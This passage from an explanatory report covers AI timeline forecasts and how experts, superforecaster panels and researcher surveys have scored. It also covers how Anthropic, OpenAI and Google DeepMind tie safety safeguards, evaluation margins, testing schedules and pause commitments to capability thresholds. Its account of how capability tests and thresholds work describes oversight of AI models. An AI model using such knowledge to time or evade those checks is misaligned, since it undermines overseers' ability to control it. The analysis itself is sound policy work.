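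Patel summarises Erdil's view as about a 20% chance, before 2029, of an explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert. If such an explosion would also bring full automation, this estimate and his 2040 median imply an unusual forecast, in which full automation is more likely in either of the next two years than in any one year of the 2030s. Erdil would be giving about 20% to the next two years, or roughly 10% a year. The other 30 percentage points before his median are spread over more than a decade, which is about 4% a year for as long as full automation has not happened.

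A government that planned around Erdil's median of 2040 would be ignoring a one-in-five chance that he takes seriously. He and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge, and that on either view society needs a much better plan than it has.

### Naam on self-improvement

The writer and technology investor Ramez Naam has argued against the idea of rapid AI self-improvement since at least 2014, when he pointed out that some organisations already improve their own intelligence. His example was Intel, whose thousands of engineers used its computers to design better ones, yet progress was steady rather than explosive. Naam explained that the problems get harder as the problem-solver gets better.

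Suppose an AI twice as capable does research twice as fast. If the next doubling of capability requires twice as much work, it will take as long as the last one. If it requires three times as much work, it will take one and a half times as long, and progress will slow. Self-improvement becomes explosive only if the work required for each doubling grows more slowly than the speed of research.

Intel may be a poor guide to that growth rate. Cotra points out that ten people don't do ten times as much valuable work per hour as one person. She compares AI's effect at Anthropic to a "time warp bubble" in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. If she is right about the size of the effect, probably no amount of hiring could have helped Anthropic as much. That weakens Naam's example, but how fast the remaining problems get harder is still uncertain. With Lifland's parameters,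 the AI Futures Project's own model produced ever-faster doublings in only 38% of simulations.

In 2026, Naam criticized METR's chart, arguing that AI is much further behind on real work than on benchmark tasks. If AI research is mostly messy work, a long time horizon on clean tasks may not help much in predicting how soon AI can do all of it. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is some evidence against this concern, though METR measured it on well-specified tasks too.

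### Institutions as the bottleneck

Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on November 10, 2026, the same day as the AI Futures Project's revision. They expect AI to keep improving fast and think it will be transformative, but argue that its effects will depend mainly on how quickly people and organisations adapt. They also take seriously the possibility that AI research will be automated, but do not conclude that superintelligence must follow.

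Kapoor and Narayanan had made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compared AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little by swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged their buildings and their workers' jobs around many small motors. A forecaster who correctly predicted the motor could still have predicted the productivity gains far too early.

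This makes their view hard to compare with Patel's. Mowshowitz notes that people use "timelines" for several things, including the time until a system exists, the time until it affects the physical world and the time until humans can no longer change course. Kapoor and his co-authors are mostly talking about effects on the world, so a Millennium Prize problem gives them little reason to revise.

Their argument is strong for hospitals, courts and schools, but much weaker inside AI companies. OpenAI's research department used AI 56 times as heavily in June 2026 as it had seven months earlier, whereas factories took decades to change. If AI research can speed up before other institutions reorganise, their slowness would delay the benefits of AI more than the arrival of dangerous capabilities.

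### Evidence or theory?

The new evidence explains why Patel and Christiano changed their forecasts when they did, but not why Kokotajlo and Erdil, who could both read METR's report, still give such different probabilities. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts depend on how likely they think AI is to automate AI research soon, and how likely they think this is to produce AI that beats people at nearly everything else.

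For example, suppose two forecasters both give a 65% chance of automated AI research before 2029. If that happens, one gives an 80% chance that it leads to broadly superhuman AI by then, and the other gives 30%. Their overall forecasts for superhuman AI are 52% and about 20%, almost the same gap as between Kokotajlo and Erdil. These numbers are made up, and Kokotajlo and Erdil may also disagree about how likely automated AI research is, but disagreement about what it would lead to is enough to produce the gap.

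Kokotajlo expects current weaknesses, such as how much data models need to learn something, to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI speeds up research. Erdil doubts that existing computing power and data would support that much progress. Kapoor and his co-authors see AI improving faster on checkable tasks than on open-ended ones, which would be a reason to expect the gains to stay narrow. METR's finding that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks is some evidence against their view, but nobody has yet observed what happens after AI automates its own research.

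So the disagreement is mostly about theory, and more proofs will do little to resolve it. Progress in areas unlike mathematics should be more informative. For 2027, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that can do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. If AI research speeds up sharply in 2027 while robots still struggle to fold laundry, Kokotajlo will have good reason to lower his second probability. If robots suddenly become good at everything, Erdil will have to raise his second probability.

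## Forecasting panels and surveys of AI researchers

Most of the forecasters described so far chose their own milestones and wording. Panels and surveys put the same questions to dozens or thousands of people, usually with a definition and a deadline, which makes the answers easier to score. Taking the median of many answers also cancels out individual mistakes, but not mistakes that most of the group shares. Groups that forecast AI have often shared the mistake of expecting slower progress than occurred.

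### Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, predicted how well language models would do on two tests. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and MATH has problems from high-school competitions. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the superforecasters expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, but it reached 68%. On MATH they expected about 13% and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model got 50%.

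The superforecasters had some reason to be cautious about MATH. When its creators introduced the test in January 2021, the best model scored about 7%, and larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones. The creators concluded that progress would need better algorithms as well as more computing power. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than the superforecasters did, and he thought most of his colleagues were more pessimistic still.

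A year later he forecast the scores for July 2023 and avoided the large error of 2021. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. Two results are too few to establish that he was calibrated.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held from June to October 2022, brought together 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics. Participants made individual forecasts, refined them in teams and wrote out their reasons (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The organisers rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good arguments.

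By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, including four about what AI could do. The table's figures come from *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament.

| AI result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
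| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results are not independent, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would probably get all four wrong. If they were independent, the experts' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. Even without independence, the experts did clearly better than the superforecasters on these questions. But the group of experts was small, and only nine AI experts answered the tournament's question about when advanced AI would arrive.

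Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The participants' forecasts of slow AI progress therefore don't reflect a general pessimism about technological progress.

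Discussion did not always improve forecasts either. Both groups predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost only about $100–180 million, which looks far too low given that training compute is growing about fivefold a year. A reader of Planned Obsolescence pointed out that the experts had started much higher and lowered their forecasts after talking to the other group.

The institute also compared the participants with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither algorithm. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such algorithms. Still, someone who expects a trend in AI to slow down should have a specific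 reason.

### The expert panel's forecasts for 2026

In 2025 the institute began polling a standing panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results from the panel's 339 experts, who include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Todd, who is on the panel, later compared several of its forecasts with what happened.

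| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Mostly below 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | On average, well below 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 to 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026, in Todd's count |

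Results on the two tests passed the forecasts a full year before the forecasts were due. The time-horizon forecast is more surprising because the panel made it so late. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel answered between April 20 and May 11, when the longest measured 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

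The experts' longer-term forecast is hard to reconcile with that one. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December takes about 1.2 doublings in just over eight months, or one doubling every seven months. At that rate, the horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027. But the median expert told the institute that AI would reach eight hours in 2030, compared with 2028 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Either the experts as a group expected a sharp slowdown after 2026 or, more likely, they answered the two questions without comparing them.

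The revenue comparison depends on OpenAI's figures, which changed in October 2026. In September, news reports had widely put the company's annualised revenue at $70 billion. Axios then reported that it was $50 billion, and that the earlier figure had counted sales through partners in full. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion in September, so the two companies' total was $115 billion, still well above the superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion.

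The $100 billion figure for July is less certain. If it was overstated by as much as September's, the true total was $80 billion, and the two companies passed the forecast a month or two later than Todd thought. Anthropic also counts partner sales in full. If a stricter count reduced its figure by the same proportion as OpenAI's, Anthropic's would be about $46 billion and the combined total $96 billion. The superforecasters' forecast was therefore too low by either method of counting, though it was close by the stricter one.

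### A group that came close

Forecasters did much better in a survey about 2025. AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, collected forecasts from 421 people between November 30, 2024, and January 20, 2025 (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Epoch AI scored the forecasts a year later.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
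| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the medians were almost exactly right, and one was too high. The median for Cybench, a hacking test, was much too low. Some respondents had not extrapolated the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on the test because these would attract scrutiny. It is reasonable to consider this when forecasting a published score, but it is little evidence of what the models can do.

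OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 24%. Respondents who answered after that had much less progress left to predict. Even so, the survey's median forecast of 40% for the end of 2025 was higher than Todd's forecast of 32% for the end of *2026*. Todd's forecast was made about seven months later and was more bullish than most of the expert panel's.

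AI Digest found its respondents mainly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were far from typical. But their belief in early human-level AI doesn't seem to explain their accuracy. The respondents who expected it after 2030 did slightly better on the survey than the rest, though the difference was not statistically significant.

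They did worse on questions other than benchmark scores. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and actual revenue was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch calculates that even with a current one, the growth rates many assumed would have produced at most about $19 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which Epoch counts as having happened. But they overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when about 0.6% did.

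### How researchers' dates for human-level AI moved

The longest series of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. It asks when "unaided machines" will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks separately when people could build machines to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* covers the first two rounds, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the 2023 round.

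| Survey | Respondents | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which surveyed AI researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. In 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the researchers surveyed put that date 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey had. They also gave a 10% chance that machines would reach that level by 2027.

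Most of the respondents differed between surveys, so these changes are not strictly revisions. Only 45 of the 2022 respondents had also answered in 2016, and in 2023 AI Impacts invited researchers from six publication venues instead of two. Some of the 13-year shift could come from these differences in who answered. Surveys like this may also attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about their field, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates in 2023, which makes a large bias of that kind less likely. If there was such a bias, the researchers who did not answer expected even slower progress than those who did.

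AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its survey in December 2024, with 1,580 respondents, and summarized the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

### The effect of wording

The two dates in each row of the table should be close together. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation, so the second date should not be later than the first, but in 2023 it was 69 years later. Grace regarded the two questions as different ways of asking the same thing and included both to test how much the wording matters.

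The wording of a question can affect whether researchers seem to expect human-level AI sooner or later than before, as well as the date they give. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved one year earlier, while the date for every occupation moved 26 years later. In 2023, both dates moved earlier, by 13 years for tasks and 48 for occupations, so that change is better supported.

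Survey respondents give different forecasts when asked for a date than when asked for a probability. In 2016, some researchers were asked for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of mastering a certain image-recognition task, and they said 2020. Others were asked how likely AI was to master it by 2026, and they said 50%. Alexander suspects that many respondents had no settled view and made one up when asked, which would make their answers sensitive to small changes in phrasing.

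Analysts add another source of variation when they combine the answers. Each researcher gives three pairs of years and probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts then have to fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and merge the curves into one, and that both steps involve judgement. For example, if three people give median dates of 2035, 2050 and 2150, the median of these dates is 2050, but their average is 2078.

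Superforecasters show such effects too. In the 2022 tournament, their median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, while the experts' was 2046. To qualify, a system would have to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a classic Atari game quickly. But in a questionnaire after the tournament, superforecasters put only a 13% chance on AI that could cheaply substitute for human labour by 2070.

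The same questionnaire asked about the probability of a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. The superforecasters' median was 3.8% by 2070 when the question presented such growth as the definition of "transformative AI", but 3% by 2100 when the question asked only about growth. The probability by 2100 cannot be lower than the probability by 2070, because the later deadline includes the earlier one. Unlike in the tournament, the superforecasters had no financial incentive to be accurate on the questionnaire, and some probably answered quickly.

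In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute misworded a report on its new panel. It had asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios in 2030, describing slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, but it reported the answers as if they were ordinary probabilities. A panellist who was certain that 30% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario would answer 30%, even though she saw no chance that most of the panel would choose it. The institute corrected its report after readers noticed the problem, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

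### Milestones that came early

Questions about narrower abilities are less sensitive to wording, and some have now resolved. The 2016 survey asked about 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. When Alexander graded them after the release of ChatGPT, six had come earlier than the researchers' median forecast and six had come later or were overdue. The only one outside their 90% interval was beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, which AI still could not do. The researchers had predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which Alexander judged exactly right.

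That balance came partly from errors in opposite directions that offset each other. Planned Obsolescence notes that progress was slower than the researchers surveyed in 2016 expected in games and robotics, but faster in language and programming.

The 2022 round repeated the questions, and its forecasts were poor. Nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast, eight of them outside the 90% interval, and none came later. Some had already happened when the survey was run. For example, the researchers expected AI to play poker at championship level in 2027, but it had done so in 2019. They may have assumed that a survey would not ask about past events. That would not explain their forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed, which they had expected to take between four and ten years.

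Alexander suggests that many people choose a length of time that sounds sensible instead of a date. "About six years" suggests a problem that is hard but solvable, whether someone says it in 2016 or 2022. If everyone had done this, the predicted dates would have been six years later in the 2022 survey than in the 2016 one, and if nobody had, they would not have changed without relevant news. The predicted date for the median milestone was three years later. The habit did little harm in 2016, but by 2022 many of the milestones were months away, so it made the forecasts for them too late.

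The researchers were furthest off in mathematics. In 2016 their median date for AI proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066. By 2022 they had moved it 29 years earlier, to 2037, but AI reached that standard in 2026. Todd reports that in December 2024 the median estimate for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than two years after that estimate.

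A researcher whose median was 2054 could have given 2026 a small chance, so a single early success doesn't prove that the median was wrong. But the forecast dates for the Olympiad, FrontierMath, publishable theorems and famous open problems were all too late, which is hard to attribute to chance. The 2054 date also fits poorly with the 2023 forecast that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The two are consistent only if AI could be better than every mathematician and still fail, as they had, to solve the problem.

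The institute's expert panel did somewhat better in 2025. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less. Experts with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. That problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes. Those with low forecasts mostly ignored the remark or dismissed it as corporate talk. In this case the company's claim was a better guide than the panel's median, although a different company reached a solution first.

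### The panel's date for general AI

In the same survey of April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel when artificial general intelligence would exist. It defined this as an AI on sale to the public that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The experts' median forecast was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

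Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. An overall probability of 50% therefore corresponds to a conditional probability of 62.5% (0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5). This is halfway between the 50% the experts gave for 2050 and the 75% they gave for 2065, so their unconditional median was about 2057. This estimate is rough because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.

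The institute also asked when more than half of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, which could be some time after a company builds it. A note in its summary gives a second definition, under which AI has to beat the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. Smaller changes in wording have shifted other answers considerably, so 2050 is better read as "several decades away" than as a precise estimate.

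Differences in wording are unlikely to explain the whole gap between the panel's forecasts and those of the AI Futures Project, which in November gave at least a 35% chance of AI matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. The panel answered before the Navier–Stokes proof and METR's assessment of Anthropic, so some of its members have probably changed their minds since.

The panel has already revised one forecast. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters'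 from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which roughly halved the gap between the groups.

### Asking forecasters what would change their minds

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a small study from August 2025 carried out with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked eight experts and ten superforecasters in advance how they would revise their forecasts. They estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed, meaning that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

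The median expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. METR then asked what probability they would give if AI systems did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether AI would be able to do such projects, which an evaluation could help settle. Few participants would have changed their forecasts in response to scores above human level on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, because many already expected such scores by 2027.

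METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That makes 8% look low, even though the two-year period would have to begin by January 2027. The finding doesn't resolve the question, because it covers only one company, uses a different measure and falls short of a tripling.

The study also asked about extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' medians were above 18% for all four events, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. A gap remained even on the assumption that AI progress had become three or even ten times as fast. The experts generally took a tripling to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform energy use, while the superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent that. With only eighteen participants, some of whose forecasts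 differed by several orders of magnitude, the medians could easily have been different. The disagreement resembles the one between Kokotajlo and Erdil, and testing AI's research ability would not resolve it.

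## How safety policies use forecasts, and when their thresholds were reached

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy based on capability thresholds. Each policy names dangerous things that a future model might be able to do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards the company should have by the time a model can do them. Safeguards can take months or years to build, so a company has to anticipate when a model will reach a threshold or be willing to stop if one reaches it before the safeguards are ready. The public record of how this has worked consists mostly of the policies and the companies' own announcements, plus a little outside testing.

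### How a pause makes up for a slow forecast

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed its best model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. The policy relied mainly on a commitment to pause training if a model came close to ASL-3 before the matching protections were ready.

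Anthropic designed its tests to trigger early enough to stop training before a model became dangerous. It aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute and tested after every fourfold increase. For example, if a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, the tests should trigger at 100. A model that passes at 99 units can be trained to 396 units before the next test, which would then trigger with only a 1.5-fold margin left.

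Anthropic's current policy gives ninefold growth in effective compute as an example of an ordinary year. At that rate, a model would use up the remaining margin in a little over two months, or in about one month if progress were twice as fast. Neither period is long enough to build strong defences against theft. But as long as the tests worked and Anthropic kept its promise to pause, a forecast that underestimated the speed of progress would have delayed the company and cost it money without making its models more dangerous.

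Anthropic also promised to forecast each model's capabilities before training it, including the chance that the model would reach the next level. These forecasts were internal and "not hard commitments". They were meant to help executives and the board know what to expect, while the tests and the pause were meant to keep people safe.

The sixfold margin depended on Anthropic knowing how test scores related to real danger. Anthropic dropped the margin in October 2024, and later explained in its list of changes that the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large a margin should be. From then on, the company had to make the case that a model was far enough below a threshold, or else treat the model as having crossed it.

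### How the three policies compare

OpenAI gave forecasts a larger role at first. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), it promised to forecast how risks would develop "so that we can develop lead times on safety and security measures". It also promised to tighten security if it forecast that a model would reach a dangerous level. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this version and uses two capability levels. "High" capabilities make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and "Critical" capabilities create new ones.

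Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, when it considered the risks the policy covers "beyond the reach of present-day models". It planned to have the framework fully working by early 2025. The framework's main thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels.

| Policy | Margin below a threshold | When the company tests | Early-warning level | Duty to forecast |
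|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Sixfold in effective compute | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Tests that trigger early | Internal forecast before each training run |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | No fixed size | Fourfold rise or six months | Software tasks of two to eight hours | Informal forecast up to the next full test |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None specified | Risk report every three to six months | None for automated research | No general duty |
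| OpenAI, 2023 | No fixed size | Every twofold rise in effective compute | Low and Medium ratings | Forecasts to gain lead time |
| OpenAI, 2025 | No fixed size | During development and before covered releases | High, as a step before Critical | Extra safeguards for models forecast to reach Critical |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | No fixed size | Aim of every sixfold rise, and every three months of fine-tuning | Early-warning tests | Through the early-warning tests |

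Testing on a fixed schedule gives less protection when progress speeds up. In Anthropic's example of an ordinary year, effective compute grows threefold in six months, but at twice that pace it would grow ninefold. Under the 2025 rule, the fourfold limit would then have brought the next test forward to less than four months. Anthropic's 2026 schedule uses only calendar time, although the company must also publish an assessment when it releases a significantly more capable model. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed makes the switch to calendar time more important than it looked in February.

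Early-warning levels are the other way to gain time. Anthropic's March 2025 policy set a checkpoint at models that could do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to have its ASL-3 security in place, or nearly in place, by the time a model reached that checkpoint. When this version of the policy took effect, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about one hour. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed two hours a little over four months later. That left Anthropic little time, but it had already introduced ASL-3 security in May because of biological risks.

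OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved in opposite directions on early warnings. OpenAI's 2023 framework had four risk levels. OpenAI later cut them to two, a change that *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as streamlining. The critical essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* concedes that every decent model would by then have been at least Medium, but argues that the lower levels were a useful scale of danger. Without them, outsiders can't see when a model is approaching High.

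Google DeepMind, by contrast, added lower levels in April 2026, though it already applied some safeguards before a model reached a critical level (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these Tracked Capability Levels trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards once a risk becomes significant. An early-warning level can also produce a rough forecast. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its early-warning level for cyberattacks and that a revised model could reach the critical level within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards.

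### What Anthropic changed in 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed the general commitment to pause. Until then it had described the policy as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The new version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It also drops the series of future safety levels with fixed lists of controls, which Anthropic had come to consider "overly rigid". Under the new version, developers should instead make a strong argument that their models are safe.

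Anthropic gave a collective action problem as its main reason: a careful company that paused alone could leave the lead to careless ones and lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, gives a second reason. Crossing a threshold under the old policy could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one.

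That incentive would make the official dates for reaching thresholds later than the true ones. Removing it may have helped. In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for research acceleration, partly because of what it expected from future models, and it could do so without having to stop. But a declaration that requires little of a company also protects people less.

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many readers thought. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose AI development was likely to cause a catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, the second version widened this exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Some people complained that Anthropic had let them believe the commitment was binding.

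Williams and Freund still saw a loss in dropping the promise to pause. Breaking it would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, and an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger. A risk report that admits to unacceptable risk while defending a release is unlikely to have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. If collective action is the problem, they argued, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. It could also have made promises that were easier to keep and didn't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for the most capable models.

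They ended up more positive than they began, because they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't keep. They also valued the new risk reports, which cover some models used only inside the company. Their judgement about honesty is reasonable, but the new policy makes safety depend more on accurate forecasts. Under the 2023 policy, a model that reached a threshold early was supposed to wait for its safeguards. Now Anthropic can go ahead with the safeguards it has, so a forecast that predicts a threshold too late is more likely to lead to a dangerous release than to a delay.

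Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, in which case Anthropic will wait until its own measures match theirs. Both require the company to judge what its rivals "will soon develop", so it now has to forecast their progress as well as its own. According to Anthropic, the version of the policy in force since July adds that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but that isn't a commitment.

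The thresholds have also changed. In February, the policy's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons was AI that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May, the AI has to be able to substitute for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, but the damage only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19. Because the capability requirement is now stricter and the damage requirement looser, a forecast for the February threshold can't be scored against the May one.

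### The European duty to estimate dates

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies for dated forecasts. Following the code is one way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories divide serious risks into tiers. For each risk, they must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached.

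A company can give its estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or forecasts made with other developers. It must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The result is much closer to a complete forecast than anything in the companies' own policies. For example, OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. If it used its own levels as tiers, it then had to estimate when it would reach Critical, which happened about half a year later.

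Outsiders can't easily judge how companies have applied the rule. Signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and under the code they are expected to publish summaries only where this is necessary to deal with the risks. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has written a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so its scaling policy doesn't have to include the estimates. The AI Act also delayed the European Commission's enforcement powers over these models until August 2026, a year after the duties began. A regulator could eventually build a good record of companies' forecasts, but a forecast with a range as wide as "three months to four years" would be little help in preparing.

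### Biology: early warnings and precautionary safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI both anticipated their first biology thresholds. In September 2023 Anthropic wrote that its ASL-3 requirements might become relevant "in the next year or two", and it saw a real risk that its next generation of models would qualify as ASL-3. All its models were still at ASL-2 in March 2025. In May 2025, 20 months after the forecast, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections.

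Anthropic applied the protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. The threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training who want to make such weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models but could not do so for Claude Opus 4, though it had not concluded that the model was over the threshold. Two months earlier, it had anticipated that it might be unable to rule out a risk for some time before a model was demonstrably close to the threshold.

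Precautionary activation makes a policy less dependent on forecasts, because uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is enough to trigger the safeguards. The company doesn't have to wait for proof of danger, which is hard to get safely. But it may restrict a harmless model, which costs it money and inconveniences legitimate researchers. It also still needs some warning, because the safeguards have to be ready when they're triggered.

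Anthropic's safeguards were in place on the day of release, but it had just made the security standard easier to meet. On May 14, eight days earlier, it excluded all sophisticated insiders, and any insiders working for a state, from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Previously, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic said the biological danger came from large numbers of people getting unguarded access, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. This is plausible, but given the timing, it is unclear whether the company would have met the old standard.

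OpenAI's warnings were less precise. In April 2025 it wrote that its models could not yet pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards, but that models capable of this were coming "soon". In June it described its preparations for a High biology rating. In July it released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High in biology, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI said its safeguards were ready. AI Digest's respondents had thought such a rating unlikely that year.

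### Cyber: from High to Critical in half a year

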